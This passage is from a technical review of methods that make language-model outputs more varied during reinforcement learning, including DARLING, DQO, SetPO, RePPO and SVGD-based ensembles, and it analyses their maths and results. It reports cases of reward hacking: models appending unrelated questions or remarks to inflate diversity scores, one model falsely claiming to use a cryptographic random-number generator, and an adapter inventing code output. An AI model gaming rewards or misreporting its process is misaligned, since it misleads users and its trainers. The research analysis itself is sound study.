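As printed, the repulsion term in VP₂O has the wrong sign. The gradient of Kᵢⱼ with respect to Wᵢ points in the direction that makes expert i more similar to expert j, and the update adds this gradient when it should subtract it. For example, if pᵢ and pⱼ are 60° apart, their cosine is 0.50. Adding a tenth of pⱼ to pᵢ and rescaling raises the cosine to 0.57, while subtracting it lowers the cosine to 0.42.

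SVGD also adds a kernel gradient, but takes it with respect to the other particle. An RBF kernel depends only on the difference between two particles, so this gradient is the negative of the one with respect to the particle being moved. Dia's own statement of SVGD correctly takes the gradient with respect to the other particle, as does *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*. The repulsive ensembles take the gradient with respect to the member being moved, as VP₂O does, but subtract it.

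An optimizer that subtracts the whole update would not fix the sign error, because it would also reverse the reward gradients. Dia's text describes the term as pushing experts apart, so the equation may be a misprint and the code may be correct. If the code follows the equation, the term made experts that are rarely active together more similar, and any improvement came from something else. A minus sign before λ would correct the equation, and implementers can test the fix by checking that similarity falls for a few pairs of experts after a step of repulsion alone.

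### What the test of VP₂O measured

Dia compared VP₂O with GRPO by training a model with 33 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token. Both runs used the same data, compute and starting checkpoint. The table shows scores at two limits on answer length, averaged over all checkpoints from each run.

| Benchmark | GRPO, 8K tokens | VP₂O, 8K | GRPO, 16K | VP₂O, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
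| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 68.2% | 70.8% | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 67.8% | 69.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.2% | 63.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1419 | 1416 | 1487 | 1666 |
| Codeforces, solved on first try | 24.4% | 24.3% | 26.6% | 30.2% |
| IFBench (instructions), loose scoring | 63.7% | 68.3% | 66.5% | 72.2% |
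| IFBench, strict scoring | 58.1% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 66.2% |

VP₂O took about 5% to 8% longer to train. The gains on instructions and on programming at 16K are substantial for that extra time, but the scores are averaged over checkpoints, so they reflect both final quality and speed of learning. On AIME 2024 at 16K, GRPO came close to VP₂O's level about 2,000 steps later.

Dia also reports that VP₂O's median written solution to AIME problems was about a third shorter at 8K (273 tokens, down from 409), not counting the reasoning before it. At 16K, the solutions were 59 tokens shorter but the reasoning was about 2,300 tokens longer, so the model wrote more overall.

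None of these results measures output collapse. Dia attributes the Codeforces gain to repulsion pushing experts toward different solution strategies, but does not count distinct solutions or measure how much answers to a prompt vary. A model that solved more problems without varying its solutions would produce the same table. Dia also acknowledges the lack of routing diagnostics, such as how evenly the router uses the experts and how much they overlap, so it is unclear whether the experts became more different.

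Even if the answers did become more varied, the Stein update might not be the reason. The orthogonality loss also pushes experts apart, and no run separates its effect from the kernel's. A convincing test would compare GRPO alone, GRPO with the orthogonality loss, GRPO with both that loss and gradient sharing, and the full method, all under the same limits on each update. Sampling sixteen answers per prompt from each version and measuring variety among the correct ones would show whether repulsion between experts makes the answers more varied.

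### Adapters with different styles

Training several models takes far fewer resources with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A have 131,072 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in W. Many adapters can share one frozen model, and each can act as a particle.

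*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes Bella, a 2025 method that runs SVGD on such adapters. Adapters reduce the number of dimensions, but different weights can still have the same effect. For example, doubling A and halving B leaves BA unchanged, so a kernel that compares A and B directly could repel two adapters that do the same thing.

The most direct test on language models compares what the adapters write. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained sets of five adapters to solve mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They described each adapter's correct solutions by four features: how much Python code they contain, how often they check their own work, how much mathematical typesetting they use, and how much they rely on lists and headings.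 The method, RePPO, starts from the objective

Σᵢ fᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ √(fᵢ fⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖²/ℓ²)

where fᵢ is the quality of adapter i, bᵢ is its average style, and ℓ sets the kernel's reach. The first sum rewards quality, and the second penalizes pairs of good adapters with similar styles.

This objective can reward worse performance. Five identical adapters of quality f score 5f for quality but lose f for each of their ten pairs, for a total of −5f, so lowering f would raise the total. When Hedayatian and colleagues followed the exact gradient with simulated walking robots, average performance fell to zero, compared with 6,200 for their modified version. RePPO therefore always gives the task reward its full weight and adds a capped push toward uncommon styles.

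They compared RePPO with five adapters trained independently under the same settings. The third column below gives the Vendi score of the five average styles, a score that can range from 1 to 5. The last column gives the share of problems solved by at least one of 40 samples, eight from each adapter.

| Model and training | Solved on one try | Distinct styles | Solved in 40 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
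| Qwen3-1.7B, independent | 42.3% | 1.04 | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 71.5% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, independent | 56.0% | 1.03 | 79.3% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 79.1% |

Repulsion clearly changed the features it targeted and lowered accuracy by about one point. Using only the words of a solution, a classifier correctly identified which RePPO adapter wrote it in more than 80% of cases, compared with 41% and 53% for the independent sets. Instructing the untrained base models to write in five styles changed the features much less and lowered accuracy more.

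But the share of problems solved in 40 tries hardly changed, which suggests that the adapters still failed on much the same problems. Hedayatian and colleagues found that the adapters differed mostly in presentation. On a seating puzzle, all five Qwen3 adapters used the same method, and one added Python code to an argument that was already complete. That adapter could not run code and made up the output, which matched the program's true output only half the time.

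The same method produced different strategies in the video game *Seaquest*, where the features recorded where the player's submarine moved. Every independently trained policy stayed near the sea floor, while repulsion sent some policies toward the surface. In four of five runs, the best policy played just below the surface and outscored every independently trained one.

The choice of features also helps avoid variance collapse. RePPO spreads five particles in a four-dimensional feature space, although each Qwen3 adapter has 35 million weights.

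### Variety without a repulsion term

Other methods keep a set of adapters varied through selection or by training them on different data. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves 32 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct by random mutation and crossover, scoring each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. When adapters are otherwise equally good, selection favours those whose three scores are far from their neighbours'. An archive keeps the best adapter found for each combination of scores.

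Guo and colleagues report that EvoPref's responses were more varied than those of DPO and the preference-learning method ORPO on two measures. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording between responses, was 0.297 for EvoPref, 0.389 for ORPO, and 0.414 for DPO. The share of prompts with nearly identical response templates was 11.0% for EvoPref, 20.6% for ORPO, and 23.3% for DPO. EvoPref also exceeded 60% accuracy on 82.5% of 50 groups of prompts, compared with 70.0% for ORPO. Without the preference for isolated scores, EvoPref's figure fell to 70.0%.

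These tests compare an archive of more than 100 adapters with single models. Several separately trained DPO models might also have less overlap than one DPO model, but Guo and colleagues do not test that baseline. Random search without evolution reached a self-BLEU of 0.379, slightly better than ORPO, so part of the advantage over ORPO and DPO may come from changing the starting model less.

The quality results also need replication. EvoPref slightly outscored DPO and ORPO on a standard preference benchmark with only about 1,600 candidates (50 generations of 32 adapters) in a space of nearly seven million dimensions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also describes the method, but with a different base model (Llama-3-8B), 200 generations instead of 50, and 52,000 training pairs instead of 170,000. It may describe a separate experiment, but it can't confirm the first.

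*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) diversifies adapters by giving each one a different random weighting of the same sampled answers. For any one adapter, about 37% of the answers get zero weight. The adapters' output distributions moved apart early in training, then came back together as they converged on the best solution. That convergence suits a search for one good protein or program, where variety is meant to express uncertainty about rewards, but the method wouldn't preserve ten different good stories.

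Training models independently with minor changes may not be enough to make them err differently. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) examines 261 adapted models that predict brain activity. Changing the random seed, the adapter rank or the subset of data had little effect on which errors the models made. Changing the architecture had a larger effect, but the models with the most unusual errors also tended to be weaker.

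Adapters can also differ inside one model. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) reports that several parallel adapters, kept different from one another, beat a single adapter with the same number of parameters on hallucination benchmarks. As with VP₂O, better benchmark scores do not establish that the answers vary more.

### What several models cost

Training n separate models takes about n times the memory and computation of training one. Storing eight models with 8 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, takes 128 gigabytes before any training begins. Adapters avoid most of this storage but don't necessarily reduce the computation. In RePPO, each of the five adapters generated its own 1,024 solutions per training step and had its own network for estimating future rewards, so a step took roughly five times the computation of training one adapter.

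Menet and colleagues reduced the overhead further by sharing everything except small adapters on the model's final layer. Training 16 members on Qwen3-8B took 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than training one. This sharing limits how the members can differ, because they all process the prompt identically up to the last layer. Menet and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble may therefore approximate a full one less well.

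A program can sample from the trained set by picking one adapter at random for each answer, which takes no more computation than sampling from a single model. But if each member has collapsed onto a single answer, five members can give at most five answers. The base Olmo 3 model's stories had a Vendi score of 6.9, so it would take at least seven fully collapsed models, each with a different story, to match it.

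## Penalizing similar answers during training

The most common way to add repulsion is to apply it to the answers of a single language model during training. The training program samples a group of answers to each prompt, as GRPO does, and gives a higher reward to answers that differ from the rest of the group. This takes far less computation than training several models, and it acts directly on what a user reads. It also changes the training objective, so a developer can calculate its effect on the target distribution before training.

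### What the penalty does to the target

Suppose the RLHF objective gets one more term:

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (λ/2) · average of k(y, y′)

Here y and y′ are two independent answers from the model. The kernel k is 1 for identical answers and 0 for unrelated ones, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the following quantity is the same for every answer that the model still gives:

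r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − λ · (average similarity of y to the model's answers)

The factor of 1/2 has gone because each answer appears in the penalty twice, once as y and once as y′.

Now take a model with only two answers, whose probabilities are p₁ and p₂ and whose similarity to each other is s. The first answer's average similarity is p₁ + s·p₂ and the second's is s·p₁ + p₂, a difference of (1 − s)(p₁ − p₂). If both earn the same reward, then

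log(p₁/p₂) = log(reference odds) − (λ/β)(1 − s)(p₁ − p₂)

With reference odds of 15 to 1 and no penalty, the more common answer has a probability of 0.94. With λ/β = 4, that probability falls to about 0.72, or odds of 2.6 to 1, if the two answers are unrelated (s = 0), but only to about 0.915 if they are near-copies (s = 0.9). The penalty's effect weakens as the two probabilities approach each other, so it never makes the rarer of two tied answers the more common one.

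The penalty can also handle paraphrases, such as the 990 river sentences and 10 worm sentences in the earlier example. If the kernel is 1 for two sentences on the same topic and 0 for two on different topics, the same formula applies to the topics' total probabilities. At λ/β = 4, the river topic's share drops from 99% to about 85%.

For unequal rewards, the simplest case is a very weak KL penalty. As β approaches zero the logarithms drop out, leaving

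p₁ − p₂ = (reward gap) / (λ(1 − s))

The difference between the two answers' probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the model still gives the worse answer only if λ(1 − s) is larger than the reward gap. With a gap of 0.1, λ = 0.2 and unrelated answers (s = 0), the difference is 0.5, so the model gives the better answer 75% of the time. If s = 0.9, λ(1 − s) is only 0.02, and the model never gives the worse answer unless λ is raised above 1.

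This limit is close to common practice, where β is often 0.001 or less. In this limit, training eliminates any answer that scores more than λ below another, however unusual it is, so λ is the largest loss of reward that the developer accepts in exchange for variety.

### DARLING multiplies quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING). For each prompt, it works as follows:

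1. Sample eight answers and score their quality.
2. Use a classifier to decide which answers are equivalent, and sort them into clusters.
3. Give each answer a diversity score, the share of the other answers that lie outside its cluster.
4. Multiply quality by diversity.
5. Subtract the group's average and update the model, without dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO does.

In one of the paper's examples, the model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the double meaning of "bug". Those two have a diversity of 2/3 and the others have a diversity of 1. If every joke has a quality of 3, multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 2, 2, 3 and 3. Subtracting the average of 2.5 leaves the bug jokes with −0.5 each, so they become less likely, although they are as good as the others.

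Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chatbot prompts, using a reward model to score quality. They compared their method with GRPO, DivPO and a version of GRPO that favours improbable answers. In the table, the win rate is how often a judge model preferred a model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. The writing score is an Elo rating from another judge, and the last column comes from NoveltyBench.

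| Model and training | Win rate | Writing score | Distinct answers in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO favouring improbable answers | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| GRPO favouring improbable answers | 69.5% | 1346 | 3.15 |
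| DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING came first on all three measures at both sizes. Its scores in the last column are somewhat inflated because its classifier was trained on the same human annotations as the one NoveltyBench uses for scoring.

Part of the improvement in quality has nothing to do with diversity. The GRPO baseline divided by the standard deviation and DARLING did not. Li and colleagues also ran the two missing combinations on the 8B model:

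| Reward | Divided by standard deviation | Not divided |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7%, 2.08 distinct | 52.6%, 2.28 distinct |
| Quality × diversity | 51.6%, 3.35 distinct | 55.2%, 5.49 distinct |

Dropping the division raised the win rate by nearly 4 points even without a diversity reward. The diversity reward therefore probably adds about 3 points of win rate and most of the variety.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and 14B base models with a second classifier that compares solution strategies. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, the 4B model solved 26.9% of problems on one try, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and 61.0% within 128 tries, compared with 53.4%. The 14B model solved 70.2% within 128 tries, compared with 60.0% for GRPO. Li and colleagues report that the 14B model gained 1.9 points on a single try, but their scores for the separate benchmarks imply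 3.9. Three of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, accuracy on one try fell to 22.5%, lower than with GRPO. The model had learned to follow its final answer with remarks about how hard the problem was.

### DQO rewards the volume that a group spans

DARLING scores each answer by comparing it with the others one at a time. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which instead scores the whole group at once. DQO embeds k answers as vectors of length 1 and puts their similarities in a matrix L. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 for unrelated answers, 0.19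 for s = 0.9 and 0 for copies.

DQO adds α times the logarithm of this determinant to the group's total reward. The logarithm goes to minus infinity when two answers are identical, which makes training unstable, so Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix I to L first. For two answers, the logarithm then ranges only from 1.10 for copies to 1.39 for unrelated answers. Each answer i receives credit for what it adds to the group:

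α · ln[det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

where L₋ᵢ is the table without that answer. An answer unrelated to all the others earns α ln 2, or 0.69α. If all k answers are identical, each earns α ln((k + 1)/k), which is 0.41α in a group of two and 0.12α in a group of eight. The advantage of a new answer over a copy therefore doubles, from 0.29α to 0.58α, so using larger groups strengthens the diversity term even when α stays the same.

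Chen and colleagues derive an optimal policy that chooses whole groups of answers with probability proportional to the squared volume spanned by the answers' vectors, each scaled according to its answer's reward. A language model that draws its answers independently cannot reach this optimum, because its second answer cannot depend on its first. At best, it can spread its probability widely, but some duplicates will still occur by chance.

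The experiments used small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for GSM8K and Llama 3.2 1B for summaries, short stories and the general instructions in Dolly. The baseline was GRPO on GSM8K and PPO on the other tasks. The table compares these baselines with DQO (α = 1, k = 4) and with an entropy bonus. Variety is the share of four-word sequences in ten answers that are distinct. Quality is the score a reward model gives the answers on Dolly, and the share of problems solved on GSM8K.

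| Task and training | Variety | Quality, one answer | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, baseline | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly, entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Dolly, DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K, baseline | 0.32 | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| GSM8K, entropy bonus | 0.38 | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| GSM8K, DQO | 0.42 | 76.3% | 91.2% |

DQO improved the best of ten answers on both tasks and made single answers little or no worse. The entropy bonus did slightly better on GSM8K but lowered quality on Dolly. A method that favours improbable answers nearly matched DQO on Dolly, but on GSM8K it solved only 80.4% of problems in ten tries.

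These variety scores measure wording, although DQO trains on embeddings. There is less evidence about variety in meaning. People compared the two models' answers to 18 prompts and gave DQO an average diversity preference of 0.66, where 0.5 means no difference. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit, the GRPO version recommended Tokyo 97 times out of 100. The DQO version recommended eleven different cities, most often Budapest, which came up 45 times.

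Raising α from 0.5 to 2 on Dolly increased variety from 0.69 to 0.82 and lowered the quality of single answers from 5.84 to 5.42. On GSM8K, even α = 5 did not reduce accuracy. Larger groups increased variety on Dolly, as the formula implies. Groups of two gave no more variety than the baseline (0.62), while groups of eight reached 0.79.

Reducing the weight on the identity matrix from 1 to 0.1 on Dolly cut the quality of single answers from 6.56 to 3.44, though the paper gives 5.92 elsewhere for what seems to be the same starting point. For two answers, this change widens the range of the logarithm from 0.29 to 1.75, so it strengthens the diversity term about as much as multiplying α by six.

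### SetPO adds a small credit after normalization

*SetPO*, by another team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also credits each answer with what it adds to the group. Let mᵢ be answer i's average similarity to the others. The group's diversity D is the average of −ln(1 + mᵢ), and an answer's credit is the change in D when the program removes it:

sᵢ = D(all answers) − D(all answers except i)

The method computes ordinary GRPO advantages, including the division by the standard deviation, and then adds λsᵢ.

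Suppose five of six answers are identical and the sixth is unrelated. Each copy has an average similarity of 0.8 to the other five answers, and the unrelated answer has an average of 0, so D is −0.49. Without the unrelated answer, D would be −0.69, so that answer's credit is 0.20. Each copy's credit is −0.04.

In the main GRPO runs λ was 0.05, so these credits add 0.010 and −0.002 to the advantages. When three of six answers are right and three are wrong, their ordinary advantages are +1 and −1, so the diversity credit has little effect. It matters only when all six answers are right or all six are wrong, because the ordinary advantages are then zero. It spreads probability over correct solutions when all six are right, and encourages the model to try different answers when all six are wrong.

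Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on GSM8K and added SetPO to GRPO and two of its variants, GSPO and DAPO. The table gives accuracy on a single try, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and five random seeds.

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, without SetPO | 47.2% | 48.4% | 51.7% |
| 7B, with SetPO | 52.8% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| 1.5B, without SetPO | 43.4% | 43.2% | 44.7% |
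| 1.5B, with SetPO | 46.7% | 45.2% | 46.7% |

A 32-billion-parameter model gained almost 5 points on two sets of competition problems, and training took less than 10% longer. The paper overstates the 7B model's gain on the AIME 2024 competition, listing it as 8.2 points when the reported scores, 15.4% and 21.6%, differ by 6.2.

The credit is small, so an accuracy gain of as much as 5.6 points is surprising. Li and colleagues varied the group size, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but not λ or the kernel. A run with random credits of the same size would help show whether diversity caused the gain.

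The most direct test of variety used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With groups of seven, SetPO raised the number of puzzles with at least two different correct solutions from 351 to 415, and the average number of solutions on those puzzles from 2.3 to 3.5. Some of these solutions may differ only in the order of their terms. The paper gives seven expressions for 63 as an example of diversity, but they are all variants of two calculations, 54 + (24 − 21) × 3 and 54/3 + 24 + 21.

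### Subtracting the group average weakens the bonus

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. This is harmless when an answer's reward depends only on the answer itself, but a diversity bonus also depends on the rest of the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the subtraction then changes what the model learns.

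Suppose each answer in a group of K earns a bonus equal to its average distance from the others. An unusual answer with an average distance of c earns c. It also raises the others' bonuses by c in total, because each distance counts for both members of a pair. Its full contribution to the group is therefore 2c. GRPO credits it with its own c but subtracts the average gain of the others, c/(K − 1). The fraction of the bonus that remains is

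(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

This is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It never reaches one half.

The choice of loss can determine whether a model keeps both answers or only one. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 0.1 and a λ of 0.2 should leave the worse answer with 25% of the probability. But if a developer includes this penalty in each answer's reward and trains with GRPO, the effective λ is only 0.067 for groups of four and 0.086 for groups of eight. Both are below the reward gap, so the worse answer disappears.

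Gao and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B, using prompts with four possible answers worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. In all twelve runs for which they had an exact prediction, the final probabilities differed from the prediction by no more than 0.018 in total. With groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best answer whether the diversity weight was 0, 1 or 5.

If similarity is symmetric and the bonus is added, a developer can compensate by multiplying the bonus's weight by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. Team-GRPO, the more general remedy, credits each answer with K times the change in the group's average reward when the program removes that answer. SetPO already uses this kind of credit for diversity. DQO's credit also compares the group with and without the answer, so it keeps its full strength unless the training code subtracts a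 group average afterwards.

Changing the weight doesn't fix a reward that multiplies quality by diversity. With two samples, GRPO gives zero advantage both to two different good answers and to two copies of the same good answer, so it doesn't favor the varied pair. On NoveltyBench, GRPO collapsed in every run with such a reward, while Team-GRPO kept the answers varied. The combined usefulness of a set of answers was 1.16 points higher with Team-GRPO for groups of two and 0.56 points higher for groups of eight.

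This is compatible with DARLING's success because the two rewards differ. Gao and colleagues multiplied quality by 1 plus a diversity term, so a duplicate still received its basic reward. In DARLING, a complete duplicate receives no reward, which creates a much stronger incentive to vary answers. The groups of eight preserved a good part of that incentive.

### Dividing by the standard deviation can inflate the bonus

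The other half of GRPO's normalization, dividing by the standard deviation, can have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer adds SetPO's credits of 0.010 and −0.002 to the rewards before normalization, and all six answers are correct. The rewards then differ only by these credits, and dividing by their standard deviation produces advantages of about 2.2 and −0.45. Any positive λ would give the same advantages. When some answers are wrong, the same credits are tiny compared with the difference in reward between right and wrong answers.

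So λ no longer controls the strength of the repulsion. The repulsion is strongest on prompts where every answer earns the same reward, including sums with a single correct answer, where the answers differ only in wording. If the answers are nearly identical, the division mostly amplifies noise in the embeddings. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) avoids this by switching the bonus off when a group's answers are too alike, but this also removes the repulsion from the prompts whose answers have collapsed most. Adding the bonus after normalization, as SetPO does, or dropping the division, as DARLING does, keeps the bonus in proportion.

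### Multiply or add, and which answers to compare

Li and colleagues also tested a version of DARLING that adds the two scores after putting them on a common scale. It reached a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers, close to the 55.2% and 5.49 reached when the scores were multiplied. They preferred multiplication because it needs no weight to balance the scores.

However, multiplying quality by diversity can favor duplicates when the quality score is negative, as reward model scores often are. A distinct answer with a quality of −2 and a diversity of 1 gets −2, while a duplicate with the same quality and a diversity of 1/3 gets −0.67, which is higher. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares DARLING with a variant that first passes the quality score through a logistic curve, which keeps it positive.

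The second hazard is that multiplying quality by diversity can reward a model for getting some answers wrong. Suppose the model knows only one way to solve a problem, and its answers have a quality of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If p is the chance of a correct answer and the classifier separates right answers from wrong ones, the average product of quality and diversity is p(1 − p). This is highest when half the answers are wrong, because wrong answers raise the diversity scores of the correct ones.

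GRPO's subtraction happens to prevent this outcome, because it penalizes an answer for raising the rewards of others. If one kind of answer has a quality of 1 and another has 0.5, DARLING with groups of eight should settle at odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favor of the better kind. The worse kind disappears if its quality is below 1/7. A developer who replaced GRPO with Team-GRPO but kept the same reward would lose this protection.

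A safer design compares acceptable answers only with one another. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that rewrites training examples. A rule checks the final answer, and another model then checks the reasoning. Rewrites that fail either check get no reward and are excluded from the diversity measurement. If fewer than two rewrites pass, none gets a diversity bonus.

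Open-ended prompts have no such check, so the threshold has to come from a reward model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets one for each prompt. It scores five answers from the starting model and places the threshold at the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the average and highest scores. Answers above the threshold earn a bonus of (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, measured against their nearest neighbour in the group. This rule is less strict than Wang and colleagues' because the nearest neighbour can be a bad answer.

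The same method, MoDA, also addresses the problem that independent samples cannot coordinate. During training, the model generates six answers, each from a prompt with a different instruction ("You are role 1" and so on). It can then learn to give each role its own kind of answer. Without a role, it answers in its usual way. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades when given different roles, compared with 18 for the starting model. On benchmarks of open-ended tasks, MoDA's Vendi score was 4.4, compared with 2.9 for the strongest DivPO baseline.

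Making the diversity bonus depend on quality works only if the test of quality is good. DQO first used a reward on GSM8K that checked only the final answer, and the model learned to solve the problem and then add something unrelated, such as a new question about powers of 5. Chen and colleagues then tried multiplying the bonus by the answer's similarity to the prompt, but the model finished a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks and went on to one about Bobby's dog. They ended up using a reward model that scores the whole response.

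Other designs try to block specific tricks in advance. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) imposes a hard constraint against very short or malformed stories. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) gives a bonus to correct programs that use a rare strategy, but only after checking that each program uses the strategy named in its label.

### Does variance collapse carry over?

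Like SVGD, these methods combine a pull toward high reward with a push away from similar neighbours. SVGD's repulsion helps a set of particles represent a given target distribution, whereas a similarity penalty changes the target itself. The penalty can therefore correct a target that puts all its probability on one answer, which SVGD cannot do, but the result no longer matches the distribution that the reward and the KL penalty define.

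SVGD also keeps the same particles throughout and moves them, whereas reinforcement learning samples answers, uses them to adjust the model's probabilities and discards them. Ba and colleagues traced variance collapse to the repeated use of the same particles, and found that drawing fresh ones at every step removed it. Reinforcement learning already draws fresh answers, so this cause of collapse should not carry over. Sampling answers in groups of eight also doesn't limit the model to eight answers, because the model itself stores the distribution.

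Repulsion also fails when all the answers in a group are identical, because they all get the same bonus and the model has nothing to learn from, much as SVGD particles at the same point do not repel each other. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 8% of groups of eight, so repulsion can rarely reinforce it, and repulsion cannot reinforce an answer that never appears.

The other weakness is low contrast between embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.7. The penalty for a different idea is therefore only 0.3λ smaller than the penalty for an exact repeat. With λ = 0.2, a different idea survives only if it scores within 0.06 of the best one. A developer can offset this by raising λ or rescaling the similarities, but both also magnify errors in the embedding.

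### Variety that nobody wants

A model's answers can score higher on diversity while containing false statements. Before DARLING training, Llama 3.3 70B was asked four times for a number between 1 and 100 and picked 53 every time. Afterwards it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53, which is better. But in three of the four answers, it also claimed that the number came from a "cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator", when it was only generating text. The false claims may have raised its diversity score, since longer and more varied explanations make answers look less alike.

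Variety in reasoning can be just as superficial. The SetPO paper presents two solutions to an olympiad problem as evidence of different strategies. Both set up the equation and include a plan to search all the possible values, then give the correct answer, 211, without carrying out the search.

Accuracy can also fall on tasks that don't benefit from variety. On the difficult mathematics and coding prompts of the ArenaHard benchmark, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and GRPO won 33.9%. The error ranges overlap, so the difference may not be real, but the additive version also scored lower than GRPO, at 32.7%.

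None of the three papers tests whether the added variety includes unsafe answers, but the threshold formula suggests that it could. If a reward model scores a harmful answer only 0.1 below a safe one, and the two are unrelated in meaning, a model trained with a λ of 0.2 and a weak KL penalty would give the harmful answer a quarter of the time. Before training, a developer can check whether any known unsafe answers score within λ of safe ones, and exclude those with a separate safety check instead of relying on the quality score.

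## Choosing the similarity measure and testing whether it is being gamed

A repulsion term increases only the differences that its similarity measure detects. If the measure compares words, a model can earn the full reward by paraphrasing itself. If the measure compares final answers, two unrelated proofs of the same result count as copies. Training favours whatever scores well, so an error in the measure that would hardly matter in a one-off measurement can shape the model's answers.

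### What each measure counts as the same

| Measure | Counts as the same | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Answers that share word sequences | Paraphrases look different, and one word that reverses the meaning hardly counts |
| Sentence embedding | Answers whose vectors point the same way | Topic and style affect the score, while a changed number or a negation may barely do so |
| Inference classifier | Answers that imply each other | Two versions of one story can look unrelated or contradictory |
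| Same-or-different classifier | Answers like those its labellers called equivalent | It has no degrees of difference and can fail on unfamiliar kinds of answer |
| Final-answer check | Answers with the same result | It ignores the method |
| Program behaviour | Programs with the same outputs on test inputs | It ignores the algorithm, and trivial changes in output count |
| Solution-method check | Solutions with the same steps | It needs a formal record of the steps and a rule for how finely to divide them |

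Li and colleagues compared word overlap with a trained classifier as similarity measures when they developed DARLING. The word-overlap version rewarded an answer for the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer in the group. On chatbot prompts, it raised the number of distinct answers in ten from 2.3 to 3.6, while the classifier version raised it to 5.5. The two models had almost the same share of distinct four-word sequences (95.6% and 96.0%), so a score based on wording would have missed nearly the whole gap in distinct answers. Part of that gap may reflect DARLING's built-in advantage on NoveltyBench.

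*ProteinZero* reports a similar comparison for protein design, where a design succeeds if its predicted shape is close to the target and its predicted stability is high enough. Before reinforcement learning, 84.5% of designs for short proteins succeeded. A reward for differing at many sequence positions, the protein equivalent of low word overlap, lowered this to 74.6%. A reward for distance between embeddings lowered it to 78.7%, but using the same distance as a separate term in the loss raised it to 90.1%. How the measure entered the objective mattered more here than which measure was used.

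Embedding models differ in what they can distinguish. Chen and colleagues tried three with DQO on general instructions and got nearly the same results, but they measured variety by word overlap, so the test could not show whether the models detected the same differences in meaning. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) found that a small embedding model, MiniLM, worked about as well as a larger one on open-ended text. On school mathematics, the larger model distinguished chains of reasoning more clearly than MiniLM did. Chen and colleagues used MiniLM for their main mathematics runs, so those runs may have rewarded differences in presentation more than differences in method.

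An inference classifier suits claims and opinions. It can detect the contradiction between "the council should raise the tax" and "the council should not raise the tax", even though they share almost every word. It works poorly for fiction, because similar stories rarely imply one another. If one story gives Dr. Amelia an ailing father and another gives Dr. Amara one, the classifier can score them as completely different.

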